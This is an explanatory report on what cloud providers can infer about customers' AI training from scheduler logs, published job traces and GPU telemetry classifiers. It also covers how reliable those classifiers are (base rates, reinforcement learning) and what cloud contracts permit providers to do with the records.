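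Files that engineers create to investigate a fault can contain much more. A crash dump saves part of a program's memory at the moment it fails, which on a GPU server might include model weights, training text or users' prompts. The Llama 3 team used a recorder that automatically saved details of communication between GPUs when a job hung, along with stack traces, which list the functions that were running. Function names alone might reveal a lot about a model's design.

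These files normally stay with the customer unless it asks for help. For example, if a timeout in the GPU's management processor persists, Google asks the customer to collect an NVIDIA bug report and open a support case. The report consists mainly of system and driver logs and is usually less sensitive than a memory dump. Once the customer sends a bug report or memory dump, the contract determines how the operator may use it.

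A written explanation of a fault can also disclose customer content. Salpekar and colleagues describe an investigation into a GPU that was silently producing wrong results. Engineers traced the problem to 32 consecutive parameters in one expert of one layer of a 2-trillion-parameter model, then identified the server that held them. Meta was investigating its own model on its own machines, but a cloud customer that put the same explanation in a support ticket would have told the operator the model's size and that it was a mixture of experts.

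## What do job schedulers record?

A job scheduler's log lists the nodes in every job, so an operator that runs the scheduler doesn't need to infer from a fault which nodes were working together. The log also records when each job started and ended, how it ended and usually who submitted it. This shows how a team organizes its work, which hardware readings mostly can't. But a customer that rents whole nodes can run its own scheduler on them, and then the log stays with the customer.

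### From request to log entry

Philly, a system Microsoft built to train models for its own products, is a well-documented example. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues describe it in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019). A user submits a container with the training code and requests a number of GPUs. Each product group has its own queue and its own share of the GPUs. The scheduler lends idle GPUs to groups that want more, and once about 90 percent of the cluster is in use, it can stop jobs to restore the shares.

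The GPUs in a training job wait for one another at every step, so the scheduler has to start them all together, which engineers call gang scheduling. Philly's scheduler spent two to three minutes collecting free GPUs on as few servers as possible. If it couldn't find enough, it released the ones it had, waited two minutes and tried again. After several attempts it accepted GPUs that were farther apart. For jobs on more than eight GPUs, 97.9 percent of delays arose because the free GPUs were scattered, and 2.1 percent because the group submitting the job had used up its share.

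The scheduler logs a field for each of these steps. The row below comes from *AcmeTrace*, a dataset Shanghai AI Lab published from the logs of two clusters where it develops language models.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `job_id` | 5778432 | The job's number |
| `user` | u5907 | A hash, or scrambled code, in place of the username |
| `node_num`, `gpu_num`, `cpu_num` | 1, 8, 128 | The job asked for one server, with all its GPUs |
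| `type` | Other | The lab couldn't assign the job to a stage of model development |
| `state` | FAILED | The job ended with an error |
| `submit_time` | 2023-03-01 00:18:22 | The user submitted the job just after midnight |
| `start_time` | 2023-03-01 00:18:54 | The GPUs became available |
| `end_time` | 2023-03-01 00:20:51 | The job stopped |
| `queue` | 32 | Seconds of waiting |
| `duration` | 117 | Seconds of running |
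| `gpu_time` | 936 | 117 seconds on eight GPUs |

Three minutes after the failure, the same user submitted another eight-GPU job, which ran for 45 minutes and completed. The user had probably found and corrected a mistake. GPU counters would have shown only two minutes of activity, a gap, and then activity again, perhaps on a different server.

Even these simple fields need checking. The lab defines `duration` as the time from start to end, but in its two sample rows from the other cluster, it is the time from submission to end. One of those jobs held 64 GPUs for 8 seconds, but its listed duration is 18 seconds, which more than doubles its calculated GPU time.

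Schedulers can store more than this trace includes. OKA's field list, used for analyzing scheduler logs, includes the account and group that ran the job, its exit code and a free-text comment. Shanghai AI Lab's own logs also contained each job's working directory. When jobs run in containers, the scheduler may also record the container image's name, which can identify the software inside.

### Public traces from 2017 to 2024

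Operators sometimes publish a job trace, an anonymized copy of a scheduler's records, so that researchers can test new schedulers on realistic work. Early traces date from a period when most models were small. The average job in Microsoft's Philly trace requested 1.9 GPUs, and about 30 percent of jobs failed or were stopped by their users. Programming errors caused most of the failures, usually soon after the job began.

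SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, collected its Helios trace from four clusters in 2020. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) reports that the average job requested about twice as many GPUs as in Philly but finished much sooner. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2022) describe the PAI trace, also from 2020, which comes from an Alibaba machine-learning-as-a-service platform. Users of the platform could request a fraction of a GPU, and median GPU utilization was 4 percent.

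Acme, from 2023, was the first of these traces to come entirely from language-model development. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) divides its jobs by stage of development. On Kalos, the newer cluster, pretraining (the long first stage of training) accounted for 3.2 percent of jobs but 94 percent of GPU time. Evaluation, which tests a model on standard benchmarks, accounted for 92.9 percent of jobs but only 0.8 percent of GPU time. An analyst could therefore conclude that the lab mostly tested models or mostly trained them, depending on whether they counted jobs or GPU-hours.

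Microsoft Azure published a different kind of record, a sample of requests made in November 2023 to two language-model services. Each row records only the time and the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer. The next sample, in Microsoft Azure's *Add Azure LLM Inference Dataset 2024*, covers ten days in May 2024. *AGFT* (2025) compares the two samples and finds that the mix of requests changed drastically within a year.

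### Releases since 2025

The largest trace so far comes from ASI, a cluster shared by 81 Alibaba departments. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes six months of its records, covering 155,410 GPUs and 14 million jobs. Online inference, which answers live requests, made up 54.6 percent of jobs, offline inference, which processes data in bulk, 21.6 percent, and training 19.5 percent. The largest generative AI job used over 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and more than 800,000 GPU-hours, a little over half the GPU-hours the example customer rents in its month.

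Other recent work covers requests to finished models. *ServeGen* (2025) uses logs from Model Studio, Alibaba's managed model service. These logs include the length of each prompt and answer and details of chat histories. *FineServe* (2026) sorts requests by model size and type of task. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and Standhartinger, 2026) released a full year of requests to many models, including little-used ones.

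| Trace | Operator | Period | GPUs | Records | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | Microsoft | Aug.–Dec. 2017 | 2,490 | 117,325 jobs | Hashed user and group, GPUs used in each attempt, outcome |
| Helios | SenseTime | Six months of 2020 | 6,416 | 3.36 million jobs | GPUs requested, duration |
| PAI | Alibaba | Two months of 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million jobs | Masked user and job name, recurring-job group, resource use |
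| Acme | Shanghai AI Lab | Mar.–Aug. 2023 | 4,704 | 880,740 jobs | Hashed user, stage of development, outcome |
| Azure inference | Microsoft | Nov. 2023 and May 2024 | Not given | Requests to several services | Time, tokens in and out |
| ASI | Alibaba | Six months of 2025 | 155,410 | 14 million jobs | Type of job and model, priority, location, resource use |
| *A Year in LLM Serving* | "CompanyX" | One year | Not given | Requests to many models | Model and user activity over time |

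Published figures for the same cluster don't always agree. The Acme paper gives an average request of 6.3 GPUs for Acme and 0.7 for PAI, while Li and colleagues give 5.0 and 2.6. The Acme averages may differ because the paper covers 1.09 million jobs and the lab released only some of them. The PAI averages could differ because one publication counted jobs and the other counted their component tasks.

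### How the mix of work has changed

The length of a typical job reveals more about what a cluster is used for than about the year. Jobs seemed to get shorter between 2017 and 2023. The average Philly job ran 12.8 times as long as the average Acme job, and the median Acme job lasted two minutes. But the median job in ASI lasted five hours, which Li and colleagues attribute to the cluster's long-running services and large training jobs. In Acme, thousands of brief evaluations lower the median.

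The growth of inference is easier to believe, but the traces exaggerate it. Shanghai AI Lab ran its finished models on a separate cluster, so Acme contains no live services. Alibaba pretrains its largest models on dedicated clusters, which ASI leaves out. Someone comparing the two traces could mistake this difference in scope for a change over time.

Within ASI, generative AI accounts for 71 percent of training jobs and 98 percent of offline inference, but older types of neural network, such as those that recommend products, still use about 70 percent of the GPU-hours in online inference. Even there, language-model serving that uses separate GPUs for reading prompts and generating answers grew from an average of 1,041 GPUs a day to 3,841 during the six months. An operator in 2026 can't assume that a job running for weeks is training, since a live service may run just as long.

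### What the log adds to hardware readings

**Large jobs.** A single entry for 2,048 GPUs shows that somebody wanted them all at the same time. Power readings could suggest the same thing, but only if the operator compared all 256 nodes. The entry doesn't prove that the job was training, because a very large model can also need several nodes to answer requests. The placement of the GPUs gives a little more evidence. In ASI, one network switch connects at most 512 GPUs, and GPUs that share a switch communicate 27 percent faster. If a user insists on GPUs under the same switch, the job probably exchanges a lot of data.

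A month-long training run may appear as many shorter jobs. Fewer than 5 percent of Acme's jobs lasted more than a day, partly because failures kept interrupting pretraining and developers had to resubmit it. At the Llama 3 failure rate, the example customer's run could appear as about 30 entries of roughly a day each, which the operator would have to link by user, size and timing. Other schedulers link repeated attempts automatically. The sample entry in Microsoft Research's *philly-traces* lists two attempts under one job number. The first ended after 74 seconds on one server, and the second began seven seconds later on another and ran for almost 54 hours.

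Developers often test code on a few GPUs before running it on a large cluster. If one user runs a job on 8 GPUs for 20 minutes, then on 64 for a few hours, then on 512 for a day, a 2,048-GPU job that follows is probably the main run. A hardware record would include all four jobs but wouldn't link them to one person's project. Jeon and colleagues recommend that schedulers try every new job on a small pool first to catch simple mistakes, which would make this pattern of growing jobs more common.

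**Hyperparameter searches.** To find good settings, developers run the same program many times with small changes. Slurm lets them submit these runs together as a job array, and OKA's documentation shows that each run is identified by the array's number followed by its own. If the example customer's 64 four-node experiments were numbered 48300_0 to 48300_63, the operator could reasonably guess that they were variations on one experiment. PAI similarly marks recurring jobs with a group number, which appears in the production trace of about 6,000 GPUs that *Prediction-Assisted Online Distributed Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Clusters* (2025) uses.

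**Evaluation bursts.** During pretraining, developers test saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, on many benchmarks. Acme's users typically submitted these tests in batches, each test needing fewer than four GPUs, and let them wait behind more important work. One test of a small model's programming ability took under four minutes, and the GPU sat idle for the last 42 seconds while other processors checked the answers. The scheduler's log shows that a batch of these jobs came from one user at one time, while GPU counters show only brief inference on apparently unrelated machines. The interval between batches suggests how often the team saves a checkpoint worth testing.

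**Failures and cancellations.** The exit state shows that a job failed but seldom why, though the running time can hint at the cause. In Acme, jobs that failed with a type error, a common coding mistake, had run for less than a minute on average. Those that failed because of a fault in the links between GPUs had run, on average, for over 14 hours on 800 GPUs. The lab identified these causes from the programs' output, which a scheduler doesn't normally keep.

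"Cancelled" is harder to interpret than "failed". *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster whose only tenant used it from June 2024 to March 2025 to develop a Japanese medical language model. Cancelled jobs took up 73.5 percent of its GPU time, and failed jobs took up 0.3 percent. According to the paper, developers often can't tell in advance how many training steps a model needs, so they set a high number and stop the job when they are satisfied. An analyst who counted cancelled jobs as waste would therefore have excluded most of the cluster's useful work.

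**Priority.** A low-priority job is usually cheaper, but the scheduler may interrupt it. In ASI, 98.6 percent of offline-inference jobs ran at low priority, compared with 5.9 percent of training jobs and 0.4 percent of online-inference jobs. If the three types were equally common, about 94 percent of low-priority jobs would be offline inference. Priority can therefore help distinguish offline inference from training when GPU counters don't.

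### How much depends on names

The findings about Acme rest partly on unpublished information. The lab sorted jobs into pretraining, evaluation and other stages using the division that submitted them and details such as job names, then published the stage labels without the names. ASI's labels for job and model types come from its users. These traces show what an operator can learn when its users describe their own work, and an operator without those descriptions would learn less.

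*OmniPilot* (2026) describes researchers' attempt to use a shared cluster's job history to advise people on running language models. The scheduler had recorded 500,000 jobs, but only 903 were recognizable as using vLLM or similar software. The log contained utilization and exit states, but not the model, its number format or how many tokens it produced. The scripts that launched the jobs might have filled some of the gaps, but the researchers chose not to search them because of the privacy risk.

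Job size and duration can still support a guess about the workload. *SAKURAONE* reports that jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3 percent of all jobs but used 73.3 percent of GPU time, an imbalance much like that of pretraining jobs on Kalos. An operator who saw the same pattern in a customer's log could reasonably make model development their first guess, even if every job had an uninformative name such as `test`.

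### What remains in a rented cloud

Most job traces come from organizations that own the cluster and employ its users. PAI is closer to a commercial cloud, but the platform still ran the scheduler. Even Microsoft Azure's published virtual-machine traces cover Microsoft's own workloads, so they don't show what outside customers do.

When a customer runs Slurm or Kubernetes on its rented nodes, that software assigns jobs to machines, and the provider's software only assigns machines to the customer. The provider therefore has allocation records rather than job records. Chameleon, a cloud for computer-science research, publishes such allocation records. Its *All About Traces* describes one table that lists when each physical machine was created, enabled, updated, disabled or deleted, and another that lists events for the virtual machines and bare-metal servers that users created. A month of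 work on a server might appear in the second table as one creation and one deletion.

The Acme trace allows a rough comparison with the example customer. Its Kalos cluster has 2,416 GPUs, slightly more than the customer's 2,048, and the lab profiled the training of a 123-billion-parameter model on exactly 2,048. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months. Scaled to the customer's cluster and 30 days, that would be about 2,800 jobs, including some 90 for pretraining and 2,600 for evaluation. If the customer ran its own scheduler, the provider would instead have records of 256 node creations and 256 deletions, plus one more of each for every node replaced.

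| Question about the month | Provider runs the scheduler | Customer runs the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| How many jobs were there? | About 2,800 | Unknown |
| Which nodes worked together? | Listed for each job | Inferred from faults, power or network traffic |
| Who submitted the work? | An individual user account | Only the customer's company account |
| What failed or was cancelled? | Exit state of each job | Mainly faults that led to repairs |
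| Did small tests precede the main run? | Visible from sizes and dates | Perhaps visible in power or GPU readings |

The allocation records contain almost no information that isn't already in the bill. A provider in this position could still find the main run from power readings or shared restarts, but it would probably miss the 2,600 evaluations, which together would use less than 1 percent of the GPU time.

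A managed scheduler doesn't guarantee a detailed log either. The customer could submit a single 30-day job for all 256 nodes and start a second scheduler inside it. The provider's log would then have one long entry, which could easily be mistaken for a single training run. Customers have ordinary reasons to do this, such as keeping the same tools on several clouds, so the provider shouldn't take it as a sign of concealment.

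### What publication removes

Before releasing a trace, operators usually delete job names and replace usernames with codes. Microsoft hashed the user and group in Philly, and *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) notes that Alibaba masked both the username and the job name in PAI. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) also drops working directories. For ASI, Alibaba also hid hardware by giving non-NVIDIA chips names such as XPU-A, and it reduced job priorities to two levels.

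Most of these traces are pseudonymous, which is weaker than anonymous, because each person keeps the same code throughout. In the job records of ALCF, the supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory, a number replaces each username, so jobs with the same number belong to the same user. Researchers need that link to study resubmissions or a user's habits. *Pseudonymization at Scale* (2022) argues that fully anonymizing about 175 million lines of logs from the Summit supercomputer would destroy too much of the data's structure. It uses pseudonyms instead, which only make it harder to connect records with people.

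A code that stays the same for six months links six months of a user's activity. The Acme trace gives times to the second, including user u5907's failure after midnight. In the early months, the lab's developers took turns being on call to restart failed training runs by hand. A colleague who remembered the schedule could probably match some of the codes to people by checking which codes resubmitted the largest jobs on which nights. If an operator hashes usernames without adding a secret value, anyone with a staff list and the same hash function can also hash every name and look for matches.

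Customers, as well as individuals, are at risk of being re-identified. *TRACE artifact*, the published code from a study of how auditors could detect large training runs, leaves out the provider-account records that the study used. According to its documentation, removing the identifiers wouldn't be enough, because rare combinations of hardware, time, network layout and cost could still identify an account. The people who made this judgment had seen the records, but they don't describe an actual re-identification. Their judgment is convincing for the example customer, because few companies rent exactly 256 H100 nodes for the same 30 days. A competitor that knew the date of a model's release might need only one row to recognize the company that trained it.

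Request records have a similar problem. *SMetric* (2026) collected two hours of requests to a commercial coding agent and stored the text only as hashes. The requests had no session identifier, but the researchers reconstructed which ones belonged to the same session and which request led to which. Hiding the operator's identity can be just as hard. Nixon and colleagues call their operator "CompanyX" in their abstract, but one of them works at a company called Chutes, and the trace's download address contains "chutes".

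## How reliably can the records identify AI training?

Much of what researchers have learned from scheduler logs depends on job names and users' descriptions of their work. An operator that has neither must infer the type of job from hardware readings, which software can do automatically. In the most relevant published test, a program correctly classified whether a GPU was training a model in 98.2 percent of 30-second samples. Even at that accuracy, about three quarters of the program's alarms would be false if only 1 percent of the workloads on a cloud were training. The program may also miss much of reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large share of some developers' training.

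### How to build a workload classifier

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. To build one for GPU telemetry, researchers:

1. Run many workloads of known types and label the telemetry from each.
2. Cut the telemetry into windows, often 30 or 60 seconds long.
3. Calculate features, which are numbers that summarize a window.
4. Give the features and labels to a learning algorithm, which looks for rules that connect them.
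5. Test the rules on examples that the algorithm hasn't seen.

The simplest features are the mean and standard deviation of each reading, but these ignore the order of events. A GPU whose power rises and falls every ten seconds could have the same mean and standard deviation as one whose power changes at random. Autocorrelation separates them by comparing the readings with a copy of themselves shifted by k seconds:

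r(k) = Σ (x<sub>t</sub> − m)(x<sub>t+k</sub> − m) ÷ Σ (x<sub>t</sub> − m)<sup>2</sup>

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the reading at time t and m is the mean. The GPU with a ten-second cycle would have a high value at k = 10 and a negative one at k = 5. For the other GPU, both values would be near zero.

The last step, testing the classifier, is the easiest to get wrong. Two windows of telemetry from the same run are often almost identical, so a classifier trained on one and tested on the other can score well by memorizing the run. Holding out whole runs for testing prevents this. It is harder to recognize a workload that wasn't in the training data, or a familiar workload on an unfamiliar GPU, and a cloud operator would face both problems.

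### The MIT Supercloud challenge

*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* gave researchers over 2 TB of monitoring logs from a university cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labeled a small part of it and invited others to beat their results.

Tang and colleagues tested whether classifiers could identify the neural network design that a job was training. They ran 3,430 jobs, each of which trained one of 26 designs from ten families, such as the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT. The classifiers received about a minute of seven GPU readings, including utilization, memory use, temperature and power. The best result was 93 percent accuracy, from a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer) using readings from the middle of each job. With readings from the first minute, no method did better than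 about 83 percent, probably because loading data looks similar for every network.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the best accuracy to over 95 percent by using each job's whole record. They divided it into 100 or 1,000 windows and kept only the mean or standard deviation of each. However, they appear to have split the data by GPU rather than by job. The 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 GPU records, so records from the same job could easily have ended up in both the training and test sets, which probably made the task easier.

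Heim and colleagues cite the 95 percent figure in arguing that cloud providers could classify frontier workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites the challenge as evidence that telemetry can separate AI from other computing. The experiments tested neither claim, because every labeled job was AI training. Encouragingly, they showed that different networks leave different traces in ordinary readings, but a classifier that can distinguish ResNet from BERT may be unable to recognize inference.

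### Training or not?

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) tests whether a GPU is training a model at all, which matters more to a regulator. It uses nine NVML readings, collected once a second: GPU and memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction.

The 1,404 runs covered nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200.

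| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training meant to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Simulations, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle GPUs |

Each window produced 166 features. Most were simple statistics, 13 for each of the nine readings, and the rest included autocorrelation and the strength of regular cycles in power. A random forest with 400 trees gave the best results, though another tree-based method came within a tenth of a percentage point. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached only 89.8 percent, so combinations of features evidently matter.

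On held-out runs with 30-second windows, the forest's results were:

- Accuracy, the share of all windows it labeled correctly: 98.2 percent
- Recall, the share of training windows it recognized: 98.9 percent
- False-positive rate, the share of other windows it mistook for training: 3.06 percent

Rahman and Tajdari present these results as applying to undisguised work, but the test used 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included most of the disguised ones. Accuracy barely depended on window length and was still 98.15 percent with five-second windows.

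They also tested the classifier on workloads and GPUs it hadn't seen:

| What was new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An undisguised workload | 97.6% on average |
| A GPU model, after training on the other eight | 99.8% on the B200, 100% on the rest |
| A data-center GPU, after training on one other data-center model | Above 90% |
| A data-center GPU, after training on one consumer model | Often below 50% |

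The accuracies in the second row are surprisingly high. For most GPU models, the classifier was slightly more accurate when trained only on other GPU models than when trained only on the same one. This is probably because many of the same workloads ran on several GPUs, so the classifier had already seen the programs on other hardware. When an operator installs a new generation of GPUs, the software running on them will usually be new too, and the published results don't cover that combination.

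### Why training leaves a trace

Training does about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference because of the backward pass, and it uses roughly three times the energy. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a customer can spread this energy use over time or train less, but can't eliminate it and still update the model.

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as processing prompts, but an operator doesn't know how many tokens a GPU has processed. A GPU processing prompts at full speed can handle about three times as many tokens per second as one that is training, and both then do about the same amount of arithmetic and draw similar power. Rahman and Tajdari found a related overlap when they tested 286 inference and other forward-pass configurations on an H100. In 101 of them, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training.

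The order of events is more useful than the total energy, because only training has the brief drop in power when a GPU updates the weights. For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari recommend running two classifiers in sequence. The first identifies whether the work is AI, using all the telemetry, including average power and memory use. The second separates training from inference and excludes those averages, so it must rely on changes over time. Excluding them also keeps it from learning how much power a particular GPU model draws.

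The classifier must have picked up indirect effects of training spread across several GPUs, such as dips in power while the GPUs waited for one another. It reportedly learned to recognize the NVLink traffic of such training, but none of the nine readings measures NVLink.

### How far the test is from a real cloud

The dataset totals about 117 GPU-hours, which the example customer's cluster would use in three and a half minutes. The average run lasted less than three minutes, so the classifier couldn't learn from the slower patterns in a real month of work, such as checkpoints every few hours or the nightly drop in a chatbot's traffic.

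Each run used at most eight GPUs, all in one server. The example customer has 256 such servers, and a job spread across them would spend more time communicating over the network. Rahman and Tajdari expect this to make training easier to recognize, but they haven't tested it. Their expectation is plausible because all the GPUs would pause together.

They also ran all the workloads themselves. The gaps they list include inference for many simultaneous users, which is the most common way to run a finished model, and ordinary data processing. In 2024, Heim and colleagues made a similar criticism of earlier studies, that researchers who generate their own examples tend to use more uniform software and data than real customers do. The classifier's accuracy also falls on some deliberately disguised workloads, to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest ones it hadn't seen.

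Finally, the results apply mainly to managed clusters, where the operator can collect the readings without the customer's help.

### From windows to workloads

The published error rates are for single 30-second windows, but an operator wants to know whether a whole workload is training. Each GPU produces 86,400 of these windows in a 30-day month. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, a GPU running only inference would be misclassified as training in about 2,600 of them.

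An operator could reduce these errors by taking a majority vote over all of a workload's windows. How well this works depends on how the errors are distributed. The vote would correct nearly all of them if every inference workload had a scattered 3 percent of its windows misclassified, but it would change nothing if 3 percent of inference workloads looked like training in every window.

Kimpson gives reason to take the second case seriously. The first classifier he built labeled all of an unfamiliar model's prompt reading as training, as one of the published current-probe classifiers had. A second classifier, whose examples included those prompt-reading recordings, made the same mistake in only 4 percent of windows. The first classifier probably failed because of a gap in its examples, which a longer observation wouldn't have filled.

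False alarms can occur even when a monitor combines results from several windows. Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked like training. With the second kind of classifier, it gave three false alarms in 29 minutes of ordinary token generation. Three events are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that misclassified windows can cluster.

### How many alarms would be correct?

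Suppose a cloud operator checks 1,000 workloads, of which 10 are training. For simplicity, assume that the error rates for windows apply to whole workloads. The classifier would recognize 98.9 percent of the 10, or about 10 correct alarms. It would also flag 3.06 percent of the other 990, or about 30 false alarms. Only a quarter of the alarms would be correct, even though the classifier would classify about 97 percent of the workloads correctly.

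The general formula is:

share of alarms that are correct = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, more than half of the windows came from training, and 97.4 percent of the alarms were correct. If only 1 percent of workloads were training, and the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, only 25 percent of its alarms would be correct. An operator with so few training workloads would greatly overstate how reliable its alarms are if it quoted the 97.4 percent figure to a regulator.

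Heim and colleagues suggest looking only at workloads large enough to matter, which would exclude the vast majority. The numbers of large workloads in the table are invented but plausible.

| Workloads checked | Training | Other | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| Largest 100 | 10 | 90 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 78% |
| Largest 20 | 8 | 12 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 96% |

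Most of the improvement comes from removing small inference jobs that the classifier could have mislabeled as training. In the last row, the filter also removes two small training runs, which is acceptable if the rule applies only to very large models.

The example customer would be one of the largest 20. Before seeing any GPU readings, the operator could put the chance that the customer was training AI at 8 in 20, or 40 percent. An alarm would raise that to 96 percent, and no alarm would lower it to below 1 percent. These figures assume that error rates measured on at most eight GPUs also hold for 2,048, and that the customer's training resembles the examples.

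The classifier also contributes less after the filter than it appears to in the last row. The filter leaves only 20 workloads, so the operator could contact every remaining customer and ask just 12 unnecessary questions.

The operator can also adjust the classifier, which produces a probability for each window, by changing how high that probability must be to trigger an alarm. If a stricter setting lowered the false-positive rate to 0.5 percent and recall to 90 percent, the original 1,000 workloads would produce nine correct alarms and about five false ones. A cloud provider might prefer that setting because false accusations could drive customers away, while a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms.

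### Reinforcement learning looks mostly like inference

Reinforcement learning is the most serious problem for these classifiers because each job both generates answers for a grader to score and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of ordinary training has no category for reinforcement learning.

The generating stage, called rollout, often takes up most of the hardware or time. *ROSE* (2026) and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) measured this in systems where training waits for the answers. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) and *Avalon-M1* (2026) describe how particular jobs divide the GPUs.

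| Source | Arrangement | Share spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Separate GPUs for each stage, about 10,500 in all | 80–84% of GPUs |
| *Qwen-CUA* | Separate GPUs for each stage, 512 in all | 50% of GPUs |
| *ROSE* | The stages take turns | Over 70% of the time |
| Gholipour | The stages take turns | 49–58% of the time |
| *Avalon-M1* | Every GPU switches between the stages | Not given |

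Beam is a language model from the AI company Reflection. Its first stage of training used 6,144 GPUs for 22 days. Its main reinforcement-learning run used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or roughly twice as many GPU-days. If the example customer divided its cluster as Reflection did, only 320 to 418 of its 2,048 GPUs would be updating the model. Even if a classifier labeled every GPU correctly, taking a majority vote of those labels would misclassify the job as inference.

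When the stages alternate, the result depends on the window length. In one *ROSE* experiment, generating a batch of answers took 7 to 10 minutes on average, depending on the number of GPUs. An operator would see at least 14 consecutive 30-second windows of apparent inference before any training began. Half-hour windows would include both stages, but a classifier would need examples of that length.

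*Singularity-Bench* (2026) plots GPU activity while an AI agent carries out machine-learning tasks on its own. Pretraining kept all four GPUs busy most of the time, whereas reinforcement learning used them in frequent short bursts. The plots cover one run per task, so they only illustrate how different the two kinds of training can look, and some of the idle periods may reflect how the agent worked.

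Reinforcement learning also does not fit some of the simple rules that Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024. They expected frontier training to use the chips at a fairly constant rate and to exchange little data with the outside world. Beam's agents practiced on tasks in sandboxes (isolated test computers) spread over more than 20 clusters in four regions, so the job must have communicated constantly with machines elsewhere.

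Network records may help identify training when GPU readings cannot. The generating GPUs need new weights as training progresses, but an ordinary inference service seldom changes its model. *Qwen-CUA* reports 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes. The GPUs could generate with weights at most four updates old, so they needed a new copy roughly every half hour or sooner. At 16-bit precision, the weights of this 397-billion-parameter model occupy about 800 GB, so the transfers should be easy to notice on the network. An operator could look for large, regular transfers from one group of servers to another, though it would first have to rule out routine data copying.

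### Hardware and software keep changing

A classifier can also become less accurate as workloads change after it was trained. For example, Reflection's engineers shortened each step of Beam's training by 10 percent by replacing the software for one small operation. A change of that size probably wouldn't cause a good classifier to misidentify the workload, but developers make many such changes, and new optimizers or number formats can alter the readings more.

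Readings can shift even when the hardware and software stay the same. Kimpson's detector of undeclared work wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the windows from an idle GPU on one day and 9 percent the next. Token generation was more stable. Given examples from several days, the detector flagged only five of 850 windows recorded over five days. But when the examples came from only four minutes of a single run, it flagged 11 percent of the windows in the rest of that run. An operator should therefore collect examples over many days and keep adding new ones, so someone has to keep labeling workloads.

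### Does an alarm need to prove anything?

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a classifier can be useful without being accurate enough to prove a violation. Heim and colleagues propose that providers ask customers with large clusters what they intend to run, check the answers with a classifier, and follow up when the result is uncertain. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules.

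Asking customers about flagged workloads is a good way to handle false alarms. In the example with 1,000 workloads, the operator would send 40 questions to find about 10 training runs. Many customers could answer in a sentence, and a wrong guess would do little harm as long as the operator asked before reporting it. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each alarm went straight to a regulator.

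Asking the customer helps much less with missed training, because an operator that sees no alarm has no reason to ask. The operator could ask every large customer at the start, but this works only if they answer truthfully, and the operator would have to check their answers with the classifier. Suppose the example customer says it is running inference, but the readings look like training. The operator can ask again, and a company that is running a finished model over millions of stored documents will have an innocent explanation. But if the customer says it is running inference while it is doing reinforcement learning, the readings from four fifths of its GPUs may appear to confirm that answer.

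## What may a provider do with the records?

A provider that can recognize training still needs permission to look for it. Standard cloud contracts strictly limit what a provider may do with customer content but put few limits on measurements the provider takes itself. A provider can clearly use telemetry to bill customers and to repair and secure its service, but contracts often leave open whether it may also use it to work out what a particular customer is doing.

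### How contracts divide the data

The AWS customer agreement (2026) defines two main categories of information. "Your Content" covers the software, data, text and images that a customer moves onto AWS, and any results the customer computes from them. AWS may access this content only as needed to run the service or obey the law. "Account Information" covers details the customer supplies to open and manage its account, such as names and billing details. A power reading that AWS takes from its own server fits neither definition, so the limits on those categories don't apply to it. The agreement's confidentiality clause protects only AWS's information, which includes nonpublic information about AWS's customers, so it doesn't help the customer either.

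AWS (2026) fills part of this gap in its separate service terms, where it reserves the right to use information about how customers use its services to improve them. It also promises not to use data identified with a particular account to compete with that customer's products, which matters because Amazon develops its own AI models. Resource identifiers, metadata tags and similar management information don't count as content. If the example customer tagged its servers `pretrain-70b`, the model size in that tag would have less protection than content does.

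Microsoft (2025) uses more categories in its data protection addendum. Customer Data is everything the customer provides through an online service, and Professional Services Data is whatever Microsoft obtains through a support engagement. Personal Data can appear in either category or in data that Microsoft generates. The limits on disclosure also cover any other data that is the customer's confidential information under its main contract. Azure telemetry could therefore have some protection even if it isn't content, depending on how that contract defines "confidential". These terms are from the April 2025 edition, but Microsoft (2026) lists a newer one from November 2026. The edition that applies to a customer usually depends on when it subscribed.

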